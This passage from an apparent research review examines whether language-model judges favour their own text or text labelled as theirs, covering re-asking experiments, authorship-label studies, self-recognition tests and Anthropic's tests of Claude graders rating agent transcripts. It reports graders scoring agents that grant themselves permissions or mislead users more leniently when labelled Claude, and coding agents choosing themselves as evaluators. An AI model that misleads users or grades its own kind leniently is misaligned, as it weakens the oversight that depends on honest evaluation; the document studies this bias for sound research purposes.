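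In this second prompt, the model's turn contained either its first answer or "xx" in its place. The user's message then described advice from another language model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was just "xx". The prompt also gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50% (no better than guessing) to 100%. Kumaran and colleagues invented the adviser, so they could give every kind of advice on every question.

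Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed 13.1% of its answers when it could see them and 32.5% when it could not. The gap also appeared in two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview:

| Answers changed | First answer shown | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, all advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B, adviser disagreed | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, no advice | 0% | about 12% |
| GPT-4o, no advice | 0.7% | 35.2% |
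| o1-preview, all advice | 18.1% | 42.6% |

(The figure of about 12% follows from the other figures for hidden answers, because Gemma changed almost none of its answers when the adviser agreed.)

The condition with a hidden answer and no advice measures random variation. The model has no new information and can't see its first answer, so it can't defend that answer or deliberately abandon it. Any change must come from random sampling of words or from the slightly different wording of the second prompt. If a model picks one of two options 90% of the time, two independent attempts will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). As expected if these changes are random, Gemma changed its answer more often when its confidence was low.

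When Gemma could see its answer and had no advice, it never changed that answer. That is not a fault in itself, because the model had no new information. But its confidence rose, when it should also have stayed the same. Kumaran and colleagues estimated confidence from the probabilities that the model gave to the two options, adjusted to match how often it was right. The second estimate almost exactly equalled the first when the answer was hidden, but was 0.21 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the answer was visible.

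### More changes did not mean better judgement

The model changed its answers more often when they were hidden, but many of those changes replaced right answers with wrong ones. Most of the changes came after the adviser disagreed, and the adviser disagreed with right answers as well as wrong ones. Only about a quarter of Gemma's first answers were wrong, so when it changed 85% of its first answers, it must have replaced right answers with wrong ones on at least 60% of the questions.

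Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the ideal response to such advice. Suppose that the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, and an adviser with accuracy *r* chooses the other option. The probability that the model's answer is right then becomes

*p*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*]

This is below one half only when *r* is greater than *p*, so the model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's own confidence. If the model is 90% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to about 79%, and it should keep its answer.

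When its answer was hidden, Gemma switched answers far too readily. With an adviser that was 70% accurate, it kept its answer more than half the time only if its initial confidence was above 0.96. Even when the adviser was only guessing, so its advice was worthless, Gemma switched more than half the time if its confidence was below 0.77.

Showing the model its first answer reduced this error. After the adviser disagreed, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 0.30 too low when that answer was hidden, but only 0.09 too high when it was visible. Seeing the answer made little difference to GPT-4o when the adviser disagreed. It changed 84% of its visible answers and 88% of its hidden ones.

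Removing the first answer is therefore not enough when re-asking. If the tester mentions that someone else disagrees with the claim, the model may reject the claim for that reason, whether or not it can find an error.

### Copying, visible facts and the stated source

The model checked the answer it found in its turn against the question at least some of the time, so copying alone can't explain these results. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by asking which of two numbers was even, a task the model always got right. In some trials, they replaced its answer in the transcript with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, but only 8.8% of its own right answers when it could see them.

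A model might also stand by a visible answer because it gives more weight to text in front of it than to facts it learned in training, such as a city's latitude. Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities, named them with random four-letter strings and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence was visible too. The model still changed only 17.2% of its answers when they were visible, compared with 33.2% when they were hidden. Most of the effect remained, with the gap falling from the original 19 percentage points to 16. Kumaran and colleagues describe this reduction as statistically significant in a figure caption but not in the main text.

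Changing the stated source of the first answer had a much larger effect. When the prompt attributed that answer to another language model of similar size, the model changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, so seeing the answer no longer made the model more likely to keep it.

Gemma stood by the answer when it appeared to be its own and gave it no apparent weight when it appeared to come from elsewhere. This is the reverse of what the evidence justifies, because another model's answer could contain information that Gemma lacks, while Gemma's own earlier answer adds nothing to what it already had.

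Changing the answer's source also changed the task slightly. The prompt described the other model's accuracy as unknown and invited Gemma to change that model's answer instead of its own. Both details could have made Gemma more likely to disregard the answer it was shown. Even so, the result rules out a general tendency to repeat any answer in view.

### Consistency, commitment or recognition

The simplest remaining explanation is that models keep what they write consistent with earlier text. Language models learn to continue text, and in most text a speaker who has just given an answer goes on to defend it. One commenter on Khullar and colleagues' online summary suggested that the models were reproducing a human weakness in this way. This explanation fits the latitude results if the model is keeping one speaker consistent, since it would then have no need to defend another speaker's answer.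 It fits the essay results less well, because most models did not become more lenient there even though the text also appeared as their own.

Kumaran and colleagues prefer commitment as the explanation. They compare their results to an experiment in which people watched moving dots, chose between two broad directions, and then estimated the exact direction. The participants' estimates were biased towards the direction they had chosen. Committing to a choice saves a person from keeping every possibility in mind, but makes later judgments somewhat less accurate.

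Unlike a person, a model has no memory of choosing an answer beyond what the session contains. In the latitude experiment, the only trace of the first choice was a line such as "My answer is b". Khullar and colleagues also found the bias after removing the reasoning behind an answer. The process of reaching the answer therefore can't be the whole cause. If commitment explains the results, the model must infer that commitment from the transcript.

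The experiments don't show a consistent extra effect from the same-turn format, where the model has only just written the patch. AUROC was slightly lower in that format than in the previous-turn format, but the models approved insecure patches more readily in the previous-turn format.

The third explanation, recognition, has some independent support. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how certain models were about the next word as they read different texts. Their measure was entropy,

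H = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the probability of each possible next word. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next word, and rises as it spreads its probability over more candidates.

G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B its own answers to twenty prompts, along with answers to the same prompts by four other models. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers, whether they appeared in the model's turn, in a user's turn or outside any conversation. Placing a text in the model's turn lowered entropy further. The version of Llama without chat training barely distinguished its own text from that of other models.

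To check whether Llama's text was simply easier for any reader to predict, G. and Lindsey had five models read one another's answers. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. This difference was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. But entropy doesn't measure whether a model judges a text to be true, and G. and Lindsey did not ask the models to rate anything. Their results show that models respond differently to their own text. Recognition could therefore be a cause of lenient ratings, but the results don't establish that it is.

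They also found that one kind of recognition depends on the original question. They asked Llama to name a food of its choice but started its answer with "Haggis is". When asked whether someone else had written that opening, Llama usually detected that someone had. Detection almost disappeared when they replaced the model's internal record of the question with the record from a question about haggis. Llama had evidently compared the opening with what the question had led it to plan. In a new session that contains only the claim, the model would have no question to compare it with.

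Models recognizing their own writing style can't explain the latitude results, because "My answer is b" looks the same whoever wrote it. Those results depend on who the model thinks is speaking. The text of a long patch or essay can also carry signs of its author, which remain when a tester moves it into a new session. These signs seemed to matter little, at least in the code ratings. In the online discussion, Khullar and colleagues report "minimal systematic leniency" when models rated their own patches in a new session.

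Another commenter doubted those ratings because nearly all the judges scored GPT-5's patches lower than patches from GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. If the judges could separate working patches from faulty ones almost perfectly, as an AUROC of 0.99 implies, GPT-5 should have scored higher, unless its patches failed more often. If the judges were poor at assessing code in a new session, they could also have missed differences between their own work and that of others, so the lack of leniency there is less reassuring.

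## What happens when the judge is told who wrote the text

A new session hides where a text came from, but a tester can state a source in the prompt, truthfully or falsely. Such a statement is an *authorship label*, for example "you wrote this earlier" or "another language model wrote this".

Labels let researchers isolate the effect of believed authorship. As in Khullar and colleagues' comparison of one patch in several places, the text stays the same, so its quality and style can't explain a change in its rating. The effect of the label is then

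label effect = rating of a text labelled as the judge's own − rating of the same text labelled as someone else's

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, put the underlying idea more generally. They call a judge cue-invariant if

Pr(*r* | *X*, *C*) = Pr(*r* | *X*)

where *r* is the judge's verdict, *X* is the texts, and *C* is any label or badge that provides no evidence about their quality. In other words, changing the label shouldn't change how likely each verdict is.

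Tapwal and colleagues had judges compare two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by older software that extracts sentences from the document. The summaries had true authorship labels, swapped labels, no labels, or placebo labels that looked credible but were uninformative. The placebos show how much a judge reacts to having any label at all. They found that both authorship labels and placebos substantially influenced the judges. They also checked the judges' explanations, because a judge can keep its verdict but change its reasons to suit the label. However, the labels distinguished language models from older software, and no label identified a text as the judge's own.

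### Story ideas under true and false labels

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested how telling a judge who produced a piece of work affects its judgement. They used ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. So that judges would have no writing style to recognise or like, the researchers gave each model 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story, and asked it to pick the 20 most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times. The models then judged these 300 selections rather than finished stories.

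The selections still differed from model to model. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the five most similar ones identified the right model 51% of the time, versus 10% by chance. A judge could therefore have favoured the kinds of story ideas it tends to select, but not its own prose.

The judges scored each selection from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much its parts depended on one another (which Chae and colleagues call dimensionality), and whether it offered a story worth telling. In the first experiment they saw no labels. Chae and colleagues used those scores to build 40 pairs for each judge. Each pair matched one selection by the judge with one by another model whose average score from that judge was within a quarter of a point.

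In the second experiment, the judge saw one selection at a time. The prompt described it either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Each selection appeared under both labels, so half of the labels were false.

| Average score, from 1 to 7 | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge had made the selection | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model had made it | 4.91 | 4.48 |

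The label changed the score by 0.43 points, and the true source made almost no difference. The rows are similar partly because Chae and colleagues had matched the pairs on quality. But the label also had the same effect in both rows, whereas a false label should have influenced the judges less than a true one if they had recognised their own selections.

The label changed the average score most for dimensionality (0.57 points) and originality (0.53), and least for coherence (0.29). Even the change for dimensionality was only about a third of the standard deviation of individual dimensionality scores, which was about 1.6 points.

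All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Chae and colleagues compared these scores with the earlier unlabelled ones to find out whether the judges raised scores under the "own" label or lowered them under the "other" label. Six judges did both. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised scores under the "own" label and left scores under the "other" label roughly unchanged, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the "other" label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both. Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label raised scores by 0.15 points and the "other" label lowered them by 0.28.

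Attributing a claim to another model when re-asking about it may therefore make the judge harsher than it would be with no label. Chae and colleagues didn't test a placebo label, though, so part of the drop could come from having any label at all, as Llama's scores suggest.

Story ideas have no right answer, so judges may be unusually easy to influence. Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled experiment with 90 research proposals written by the same ten models. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not among the judges, first rewrote all the proposals in a similar style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Perhaps judges that rated a proposal as more novel also rated it as harder to carry out.

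### The same judges without labels

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, with 4.88 for its own and 3.79 for the rest. Grok 4.3 and the smaller of two Qwen models scored their own selections lower than the rest, by 0.67 and 0.90 points.

These gaps say little about bias until one knows how good the selections were. Nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections among the best, so Kimi could score them highly without favouring itself. Chae and colleagues handled this with a statistical model in which

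score = baseline + *β* × (1 if the selection is the judge's own, otherwise 0) + judge's severity + selecting model's quality + quality of the particular selection + noise

Here *β* measures how many more points a judge gives its own selections than its general severity and the other judges' ratings would predict. With all ten judges, *β* was 0.18. But Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 barely distinguished between selections, putting at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores in every category. Without those two judges, *β* fell to 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

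Judges that score everything alike can appear to favour their own selections. Suppose a judge's own selections are a point worse than average, and the judge gives every selection a 6. The statistical model predicts a 5 for the judge's own selections, so the extra point counts as favouritism. This may be what happened with Llama and Mistral.

Chae and colleagues conclude that self-preference disappears once the controls are in place, but that conclusion depends heavily on leaving out the two judges. When they kept all ten and let the size of the self-preference vary by judge, the average was again 0.18, but the confidence interval now ran from −0.08 to 0.44, which includes both zero and an effect as large as the labels'. The estimates varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The ten models therefore showed no reliable shared tendency to favour their own unlabelled selections,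 but some of them may still have favoured or disfavoured their own.

The label effect is more secure. It stayed about the same, at 0.47 points, when Chae and colleagues left out Llama and Mistral.

### When the label is a name

Chae and colleagues avoided naming any model because a name's reputation could affect the scores. They describe an earlier study in which Saraf and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial judges blog posts with true, false or no labels. The label "Claude" raised scores from all the judges, and "Gemini" lowered them. Claude therefore seemed to favour itself and Gemini seemed to mark itself down, although the judges may just have shared an opinion of the two names.

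With two judges, a little algebra can separate reputation from self-preference. Suppose that the name "Claude" is worth *c* points more than "Gemini" to either judge, and that a judge adds *s* points when the name is its own. Then

Claude's gap in favour of its own name = *s* + *c*

Gemini's gap in favour of its own name = *s* − *c*

The average of the two gaps is *s*, the self-preference. If *c* is larger than *s*, Claude appears biased toward itself and Gemini appears biased against itself, as in the blog-post study, even if *s* is zero. The method assumes that, self-preference aside, the two names affect both judges in the same way, which may not be true.

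### Claude models and transcripts said to be by Claude

Anthropic uses Claude models to grade the behaviour of other Claude models, so a grader that scored them too leniently could hide a safety problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on that model's abilities and safety, includes a test for this bias.

Anthropic asked models to read records of an AI agent carrying out tasks and score how safely the agent had behaved, on a ten-point scale. In some records, the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The prompt attributed the record either to Claude or to another frontier model, but all the records came from a Haiku-class model (Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line). None of the tested models was the true author, so the result could not depend on whether a grader recognised its own work.

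Claude Haiku 4.5 measurably favoured records labelled as Claude's. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did so by less than 0.2 points out of ten. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the difference was under 0.1 points and could have been due to chance.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports four versions of the test. They differ in whether the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a session) identifies the grader as Claude and whether the grader reasons before scoring. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias in any version. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, showed a small but statistically significant bias, which reached 0.4 points in one version.

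Anthropic ran the test again for Mythos 5 in June (*System Card* for Mythos 5, 2026) and for Mythos 5.1 in September. Mythos 5.1 had a clear but small bias of 0.1 points. The *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (2026) calls it the first model since Opus 4.7 with a clear bias, so Mythos 5 presumably had none. Progress has not been steady, but all the figures are small.

Anthropic calls the effect in Mythos 5.1 "self-recognition bias", although the grader doesn't need to recognise anything because the prompt names the author. A low score on this test also doesn't show that a model would judge its own unlabelled text impartially, since that depends on whether it can recognise the text unaided.

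Some of the favouritism could come from Claude's reputation rather than from graders favouring themselves. Any grader that has learned that Claude models usually behave well might judge a doubtful action more leniently when it is labelled as Claude's. Telling the grader in the system prompt that it is Claude helps to separate the two explanations, because the label then refers to the grader itself, while what the grader has learned about Claude stays the same. Anthropic reports that Haiku 4.5 and similar earlier models showed especially strong favouritism with this reminder, so reputation was probably not the whole cause.

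### Telling a model that it is a different model

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) kept the material the same but changed which model they told the judge it was.

The first experiment used a word task adapted from research on people's unconscious attitudes. A model receives the names of two models and a list of words such as "love", "peace", "hate" and "war", and puts one of the names after each word. On the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, each model usually put its own name after the good words and its rival's after the bad ones. Between 87% and 98% of the answers favoured the model itself.

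When Lehr and colleagues repeated the task with GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface that other programs use, the preference disappeared, with only 51% to 53% of the answers favouring GPT, about what chance would produce. They suspected that the model could no longer identify itself. On the website, a system prompt appears to tell the model that it is ChatGPT, but the API has no such prompt by default. When the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash through the API which version of Claude they were, both models answered Claude 2.0.

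Lehr and colleagues then added one line to the system prompt to tell each model who it was. When told its true identity, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini in 94% of its answers. When falsely told that it was Gemini, it did so in only 0.2%. Gemini mostly behaved the same way, but when told that it was GPT, it favoured the two about equally instead of preferring GPT. The effect also appeared with "Kingo", a model that Lehr and colleagues had made up and that therefore had no reputation to explain the result.

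The word task forces a choice and has no correct answers. In a more realistic test, Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini to rate job applicants who had praised one model and dismissed another, as well as security software and medical chatbots built on one model or the other. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the ratings favoured the option linked to the model the rater had been told it was. One of the largest shifts was in ratings of the chatbots' safety. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it gave the GPT-powered chatbot 4.77 and the Gemini-powered one 4.61. When it was told it was Gemini, it gave them 4.57 and 5.12.

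Each model took both a true and a false identity, so the algebra for *s* and *c* works here without a second judge. Under their true identities, the models favoured the option connected with themselves by an average of 0.08 points. Under false identities, they favoured the option connected with the model they were told they were by 0.24 points. The effect of identity is the average of the two, 0.16 points. Each result differs from that average by 0.08 points, which is the models' preference for their rivals' options under either identity.

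Neither model had written the material in these tests, so the results don't show how either would rate its own work. They do expose a weakness in tests that label text with a model's name. If GPT-4o doesn't know that it is GPT, it can't tell from the label "written by GPT" that the text is its own. Such a test could find no bias merely because the judge never connected the name with itself. The label "You wrote this" avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what name the model thinks it has.

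### Coding agents that graded fairly but chose themselves

Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* reports a test of two coding agents, programs in which a model writes and edits software with little supervision. The agents were Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex. Each agent graded 25 pieces of code of varying quality. The code was randomly labeled "Claude", "Codex" or "a human programmer", or had no label.

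Free Systems found no meaningful leniency towards code said to come from the agent's own company. Claude gave code labelled "Claude" and code labelled "Codex" about the same grades. Codex slightly preferred its own label to Claude's. Among the named authors, both agents graded code labelled as human highest. Chae and colleagues discuss another study with a similar result, in which judges ranked the label "Human" above "LLM".

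These agents could probably identify themselves. In the same project, Free Systems asked them to write programs that call an AI model. When free to choose, Claude used Anthropic's software tools more than 80% of the time, and Codex used OpenAI's almost every time. They also nearly always chose their own model when asked to pick a judge for an evaluation. Even when the prompt recommended a competitor, Claude chose itself 92% of the time.

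Much of Claude's preference for itself came from Claude Code, the program around the model. Through the API, without Claude Code, the model chose itself only 7% of the time after the same recommendation. This resembles the difference Lehr and colleagues found between the websites and the API. But Claude Code also supplies a description of a skill for building with Anthropic's tools, and the model cited that description in its reasoning in one case, so the model's knowledge of its own name was not the only influence.

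### The effects on one scale

Lehr and colleagues call self-preference "extreme", while Free Systems found it negligible in code reviews. Much of that disagreement disappears when the effects are expressed as a share of the rating scale's range, which is six points for a scale from 1 to 7.

| Judge and material | Difference in points | Share of range |
|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues: ten models, story selections | 0.43 of 6 | 7% |
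| The same test, Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 0.30 of 6 | 5% |
| Chae and colleagues: ten models, research proposals (overall) | 0.20 of 9 | 2% |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, agent records | up to 0.4 of 10 | up to 4% |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, agent records | under 0.2 of 10 | under 2% |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5.1, agent records | 0.1 of 10 | 1% |
| Lehr and colleagues: GPT-4o and Gemini, applicants and products | 0.16 of at least 5 | at most 3% |

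(The last row gives a limit because some of the average ratings were close to 5.9, so the scale must have gone up to at least 6.)

Claude Opus 4.7 appears in two of these studies, with an effect of 5% in one and up to 4% in the other, even though the material and labels were very different. Khullar and colleagues' result is also in this range, since explicit labels usually moved their code ratings by no more than half a point out of ten. The code reviews in *The Quiet Bundling* don't clearly conflict with the other results, because a test with 25 pieces of code could easily miss an effect of 1% or 2%.

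The remaining variation probably has several causes. The effect was larger for story ideas, where judges had more freedom than with records of an agent breaking rules. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the two labels also varied by model, from 0.19 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.65 for the smaller Qwen model. The wording of the labels may also matter, but no study has compared "you wrote this" with the judge's own name on the same texts.

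The preference looks much larger in the word task and the choice of software tools because both force the model to pick one option. Suppose a judge rates its own option 0.1 points higher on average, and the gap varies randomly between attempts with a standard deviation of 0.05. The judge will then choose its own option about 98% of the time, although the preference would barely show on a rating scale. Coding agents may also have good reasons to choose their own company's tools, such as knowing them better.

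When a tester re-asks about a single claim, an effect of this size should mostly matter if the model is nearly undecided. But if the tester asks the model to choose between its own claim and a rival of similar quality, a label could decide the result nearly every time.

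## Whether models recognise their own text when no one tells them

A model that can tell its own writing style from others may treat an unlabelled claim copied from its earlier answer as leniently as one labelled "you wrote this". When re-asked, it would then miss some errors that it is able to detect. This can happen only if the model recognises its text and becomes more lenient as a result, and researchers disagree about both.

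### The news-summary experiment

The idea that recognition causes self-preference comes mainly from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Llama 2 7B summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each article also came with a human-written summary.

In the paired test, Panickssery and colleagues showed a model an article with two summaries, one of them the model's own, and asked in separate prompts which summary it had written and which was better. In the single-text test, they showed it one summary and asked it either whether it had written the summary or to rate it from 1 to 5. They asked each paired question twice, with the summaries in opposite orders, and averaged the model's confidence, because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's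 58% and Llama 2's 89%.

GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its own summaries from those written by GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people, where guessing would give 50%. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones, and Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When the models were shown one text at a time, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance, although it almost always answered that it had not written the text, even when it had. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to answer that they had written whatever they were shown.

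The models also preferred their own summaries in the paired test. Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings to show how much of this preference was deserved. But when two models compared their summaries, each model's preference for its own added up to more than 100%, so both must sometimes have preferred their own summary of the same article.

Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using labelled pairs from 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%. Other training runs changed recognition by different amounts, and some lowered it. Across all the trained versions, preference for their own summaries increased roughly linearly with the ability to recognise them. Training on one collection of articles had the same effect when the models were tested on the other.

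### What the causal claim rests on

A straight-line relationship between recognition and preference doesn't show that recognition causes preference, because something else, such as the training itself, could raise both. To check this, Panickssery and colleagues trained other versions to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. They also trained one version to always answer "1" and another to answer at random. All these versions fell on the same line, so recognition predicted preference even when the training had nothing to do with authorship.

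The last two controls are weaker than they look. A model that always answers "1" scores exactly one half on both questions once the two orders are averaged, and a model that answers at random scores about one half. Both models would fall on the line even if recognition and preference were unrelated.

The models' summaries were evidently no better after training, which counts against another possible explanation, that better summaries were both easier to recognise and worth preferring. Excluding some runs whose output had broken down, the models' average preference for summaries by a newly trained version over those by the original was 0.46, where 0.5 is neutral.

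Panickssery and colleagues also labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On one of the two collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary falsely labelled as their own. The swap had no clear effect on the other collection or on Llama 2. Like other experiments with labels, this shows that naming an author can change a model's preference, but not that the model identifies the author without a label.

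A more basic problem is that the two prompts were almost the same. Each gave an article and two summaries and asked for "1" or "2". A model trained to give the number of its own summary might keep doing so when asked which summary is better, without recognising its own text. Panickssery and colleagues say that their experiments support the causal hypothesis but do not fully validate it. They also limit the hypothesis to models as a whole, so a model that is better at recognising its own text should show more self-preference, but recognition need not explain any particular choice.

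St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, trained models to identify another model's text as their own. If models prefer their own text because they recognise it, this training should shift the preference to the other model's text. They trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify text by Qwen 3.0 30B as its own, then had it rank several models' answers to 805 instructions. Qwen's answers rose by an average of 1.14 places. When they trained Qwen to identify a larger GPT-OSS model's text as its own, that model's answers rose by 0.33 places.

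This is better evidence, because it shows a judge's preference shifting towards the text it has learned to claim as its own. However, it doesn't fully remove the problem of similar prompts. Models trained to recognise their own text raised their ranking of it most when the training format was closest to the ranking task, as one would expect if a habit of choosing certain text had carried over. Llama 3.1 8B even ranked its own answers lower after five of seven kinds of training.

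### Models that chose the best answer

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found no consistent self-recognition in ten leading models of the time. The models wrote "security questions", like those banks use to identify customers, which were meant to draw out answers that revealed which model had written them. All ten models answered the questions without being told what the questions were for. Each model then tried to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

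When Davidson and colleagues asked models which answer they had written, some did better than chance and others did much worse, because most of them chose answers from the stronger models. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. The pattern was similar when the models were asked which answer they preferred.

The method used earlier to separate a name's reputation from self-preference gives a rough division here. Suppose that recognition adds *r* percentage points to a model's chance of choosing its own answer, and that quality adds *q* points to the chance of choosing Opus's answer. Then

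Opus choosing its own answer = 50 + *r* + *q* = 88

GPT-3.5 choosing its own answer = 50 + *r* − *q* = 30

This gives *r* = 9 and *q* = 29, so quality mattered about three times as much as recognition. This result comes from only one pair of models, and the calculation assumes that both recognise their own text equally well.

On a few questions, some models picked out their own answers more than 90% of the time. These answers often had an obvious giveaway, such as a stock opening, a refusal or unusual formatting. At most five of the ten models scored above 70% on any one question.

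Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten newer models on 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words. Each model wrote a tenth of each set. When the models picked the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10–11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Between 94% and 97.7% of their answers named GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves as the author.

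To pass this test, a model had to recognise its own text and also give its own name correctly. Lehr and colleagues had found that models often get their names wrong when no system prompt supplies them. In one case, GPT-5 rejected the option "gpt-5" on the grounds that OpenAI had not yet released it. A model could therefore recognise its own text and still give the wrong name.

In their other task, Bai and colleagues showed a model one text and asked whether the text was its own, without asking it to name the source. Most models usually said no. Since nine texts in ten came from other models, always saying no would have been right 90% of the time, but the ten models averaged 82% accuracy on the short texts and 72% on the long ones.

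A model can score below 90% and still have some ability to recognise its own text. For example, a model that claimed 60% of its own texts and 20% of everyone else's would be right only 78% of the time (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 80%). Bai and colleagues therefore also used the F1 score, which penalises both false claims of authorship and missed texts. No model reached 30%, and a model that always said yes would have scored 18%. Some denials came from caution. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that it should say no because it wasn't certain.

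### One text or two

Much of the disagreement comes from whether a model is shown one text or two. Suppose a model puts the chance that it wrote a text at 20% for its own texts and 10% for other people's. If it is asked about one text at a time, it will always answer no and appear unable to recognise its own writing. If it is shown one of each and has to choose, it will pick its own every time.

Showing a model a pair of texts also lets it compare styles directly, but gives its opinion of their quality more influence on its answer. St. Amand and colleagues tested 21 models on summaries, code, conversation and questions about safety. They found that models tended to claim the text they thought was better, and that when models judged pairs, their answers about authorship and quality were closely related.

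To separate recognition from quality, they used Elo scores, which rate models by how often people prefer their answers to those of other models. For each judge they fitted

accuracy = *α* + *β* × (judge's Elo score − other author's Elo score)

Here *α* is the estimated accuracy when the two models are equally strong, and *β* is how much accuracy rises with the judge's advantage. When the judge chose between two texts in a user's message, an advantage of 100 Elo points raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points. The estimates of *α* below are for texts in a user's message, where a tester would put a re-asked claim.

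| Judge, against an equally strong model | Choosing between two texts | Judging one text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44% | 46% |
| Average of all judges with an Elo score | 60% | 54% |

(Guessing gives 50% in both columns.)

Most models therefore recognised their own text slightly better than chance even without an advantage in quality, though some did so only when the texts were shown in pairs. The adjustment is rough, because two models with equal Elo scores may not be equally good at a given task. St. Amand and colleagues also didn't control for the texts' length or correctness.

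Re-asking usually presents one claim, so the average of 54% is the more relevant figure. But that figure comes from asking models whether they wrote a text, while re-asking means asking whether a claim is true. A model's own style could influence its judgement of the claim even if it would answer that it had not written the text.

*Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests for such unreported recognition in three small open models. Asked about one text at a time, the models were right only 39% to 49% of the time on average. The researchers then recorded each model's internal state after it had read its own texts and texts by other authors. For each of these two groups, they calculated the main directions in which the states varied, and they assigned a new text to the group whose directions captured more of its state. When they edited the model's internal state to match that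 assignment, accuracy rose to between 66% and 88%.

The improvement shows that the models' internal states differed by author. It doesn't show that the models recognised the author, because the researchers calculated who the author was and then imposed that result on the model through the edit. A classifier trained on a model's internal states might also work well at telling two human novelists apart, even though the model wrote neither novelist's text. The same objection applies to *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), which reports that a simple classifier could use internal states to distinguish a model's news summaries from human ones, even when the summaries were very short.

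G. and Lindsey found that models are more certain of the next word when reading their own text. They also found that when they asked a model explicitly whether someone else had supplied the start of its answer, it used a separate mechanism that became active just before it replied. A model's denial that it wrote a text is therefore poor evidence that it processes the text as it would someone else's.

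The results also suggest that training determines whether the effect extends to a new session. In OLMo 3, an open model with published intermediate versions, training on example conversations made the model more certain with its own text only when that text was in the model's own turn. When the text was in a user's message, the model was less certain with its own text than with that of other models. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, it was more certain with its own text in both places.

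### Whether familiarity is enough

A judge could also favour its own text without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that judges favour any text they find predictable, and that their own text is usually the most predictable to them.

They measured predictability with perplexity. If a model gives the *n* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ as it reads them in order, then

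perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives the words of "She closed the door" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 64^(1/4), or about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely words. Replacing "closed" with "shut" hardly changes the meaning, but if "shut" has a probability of only 1/64 and the other words keep their probabilities, the perplexity doubles to about 5.7.

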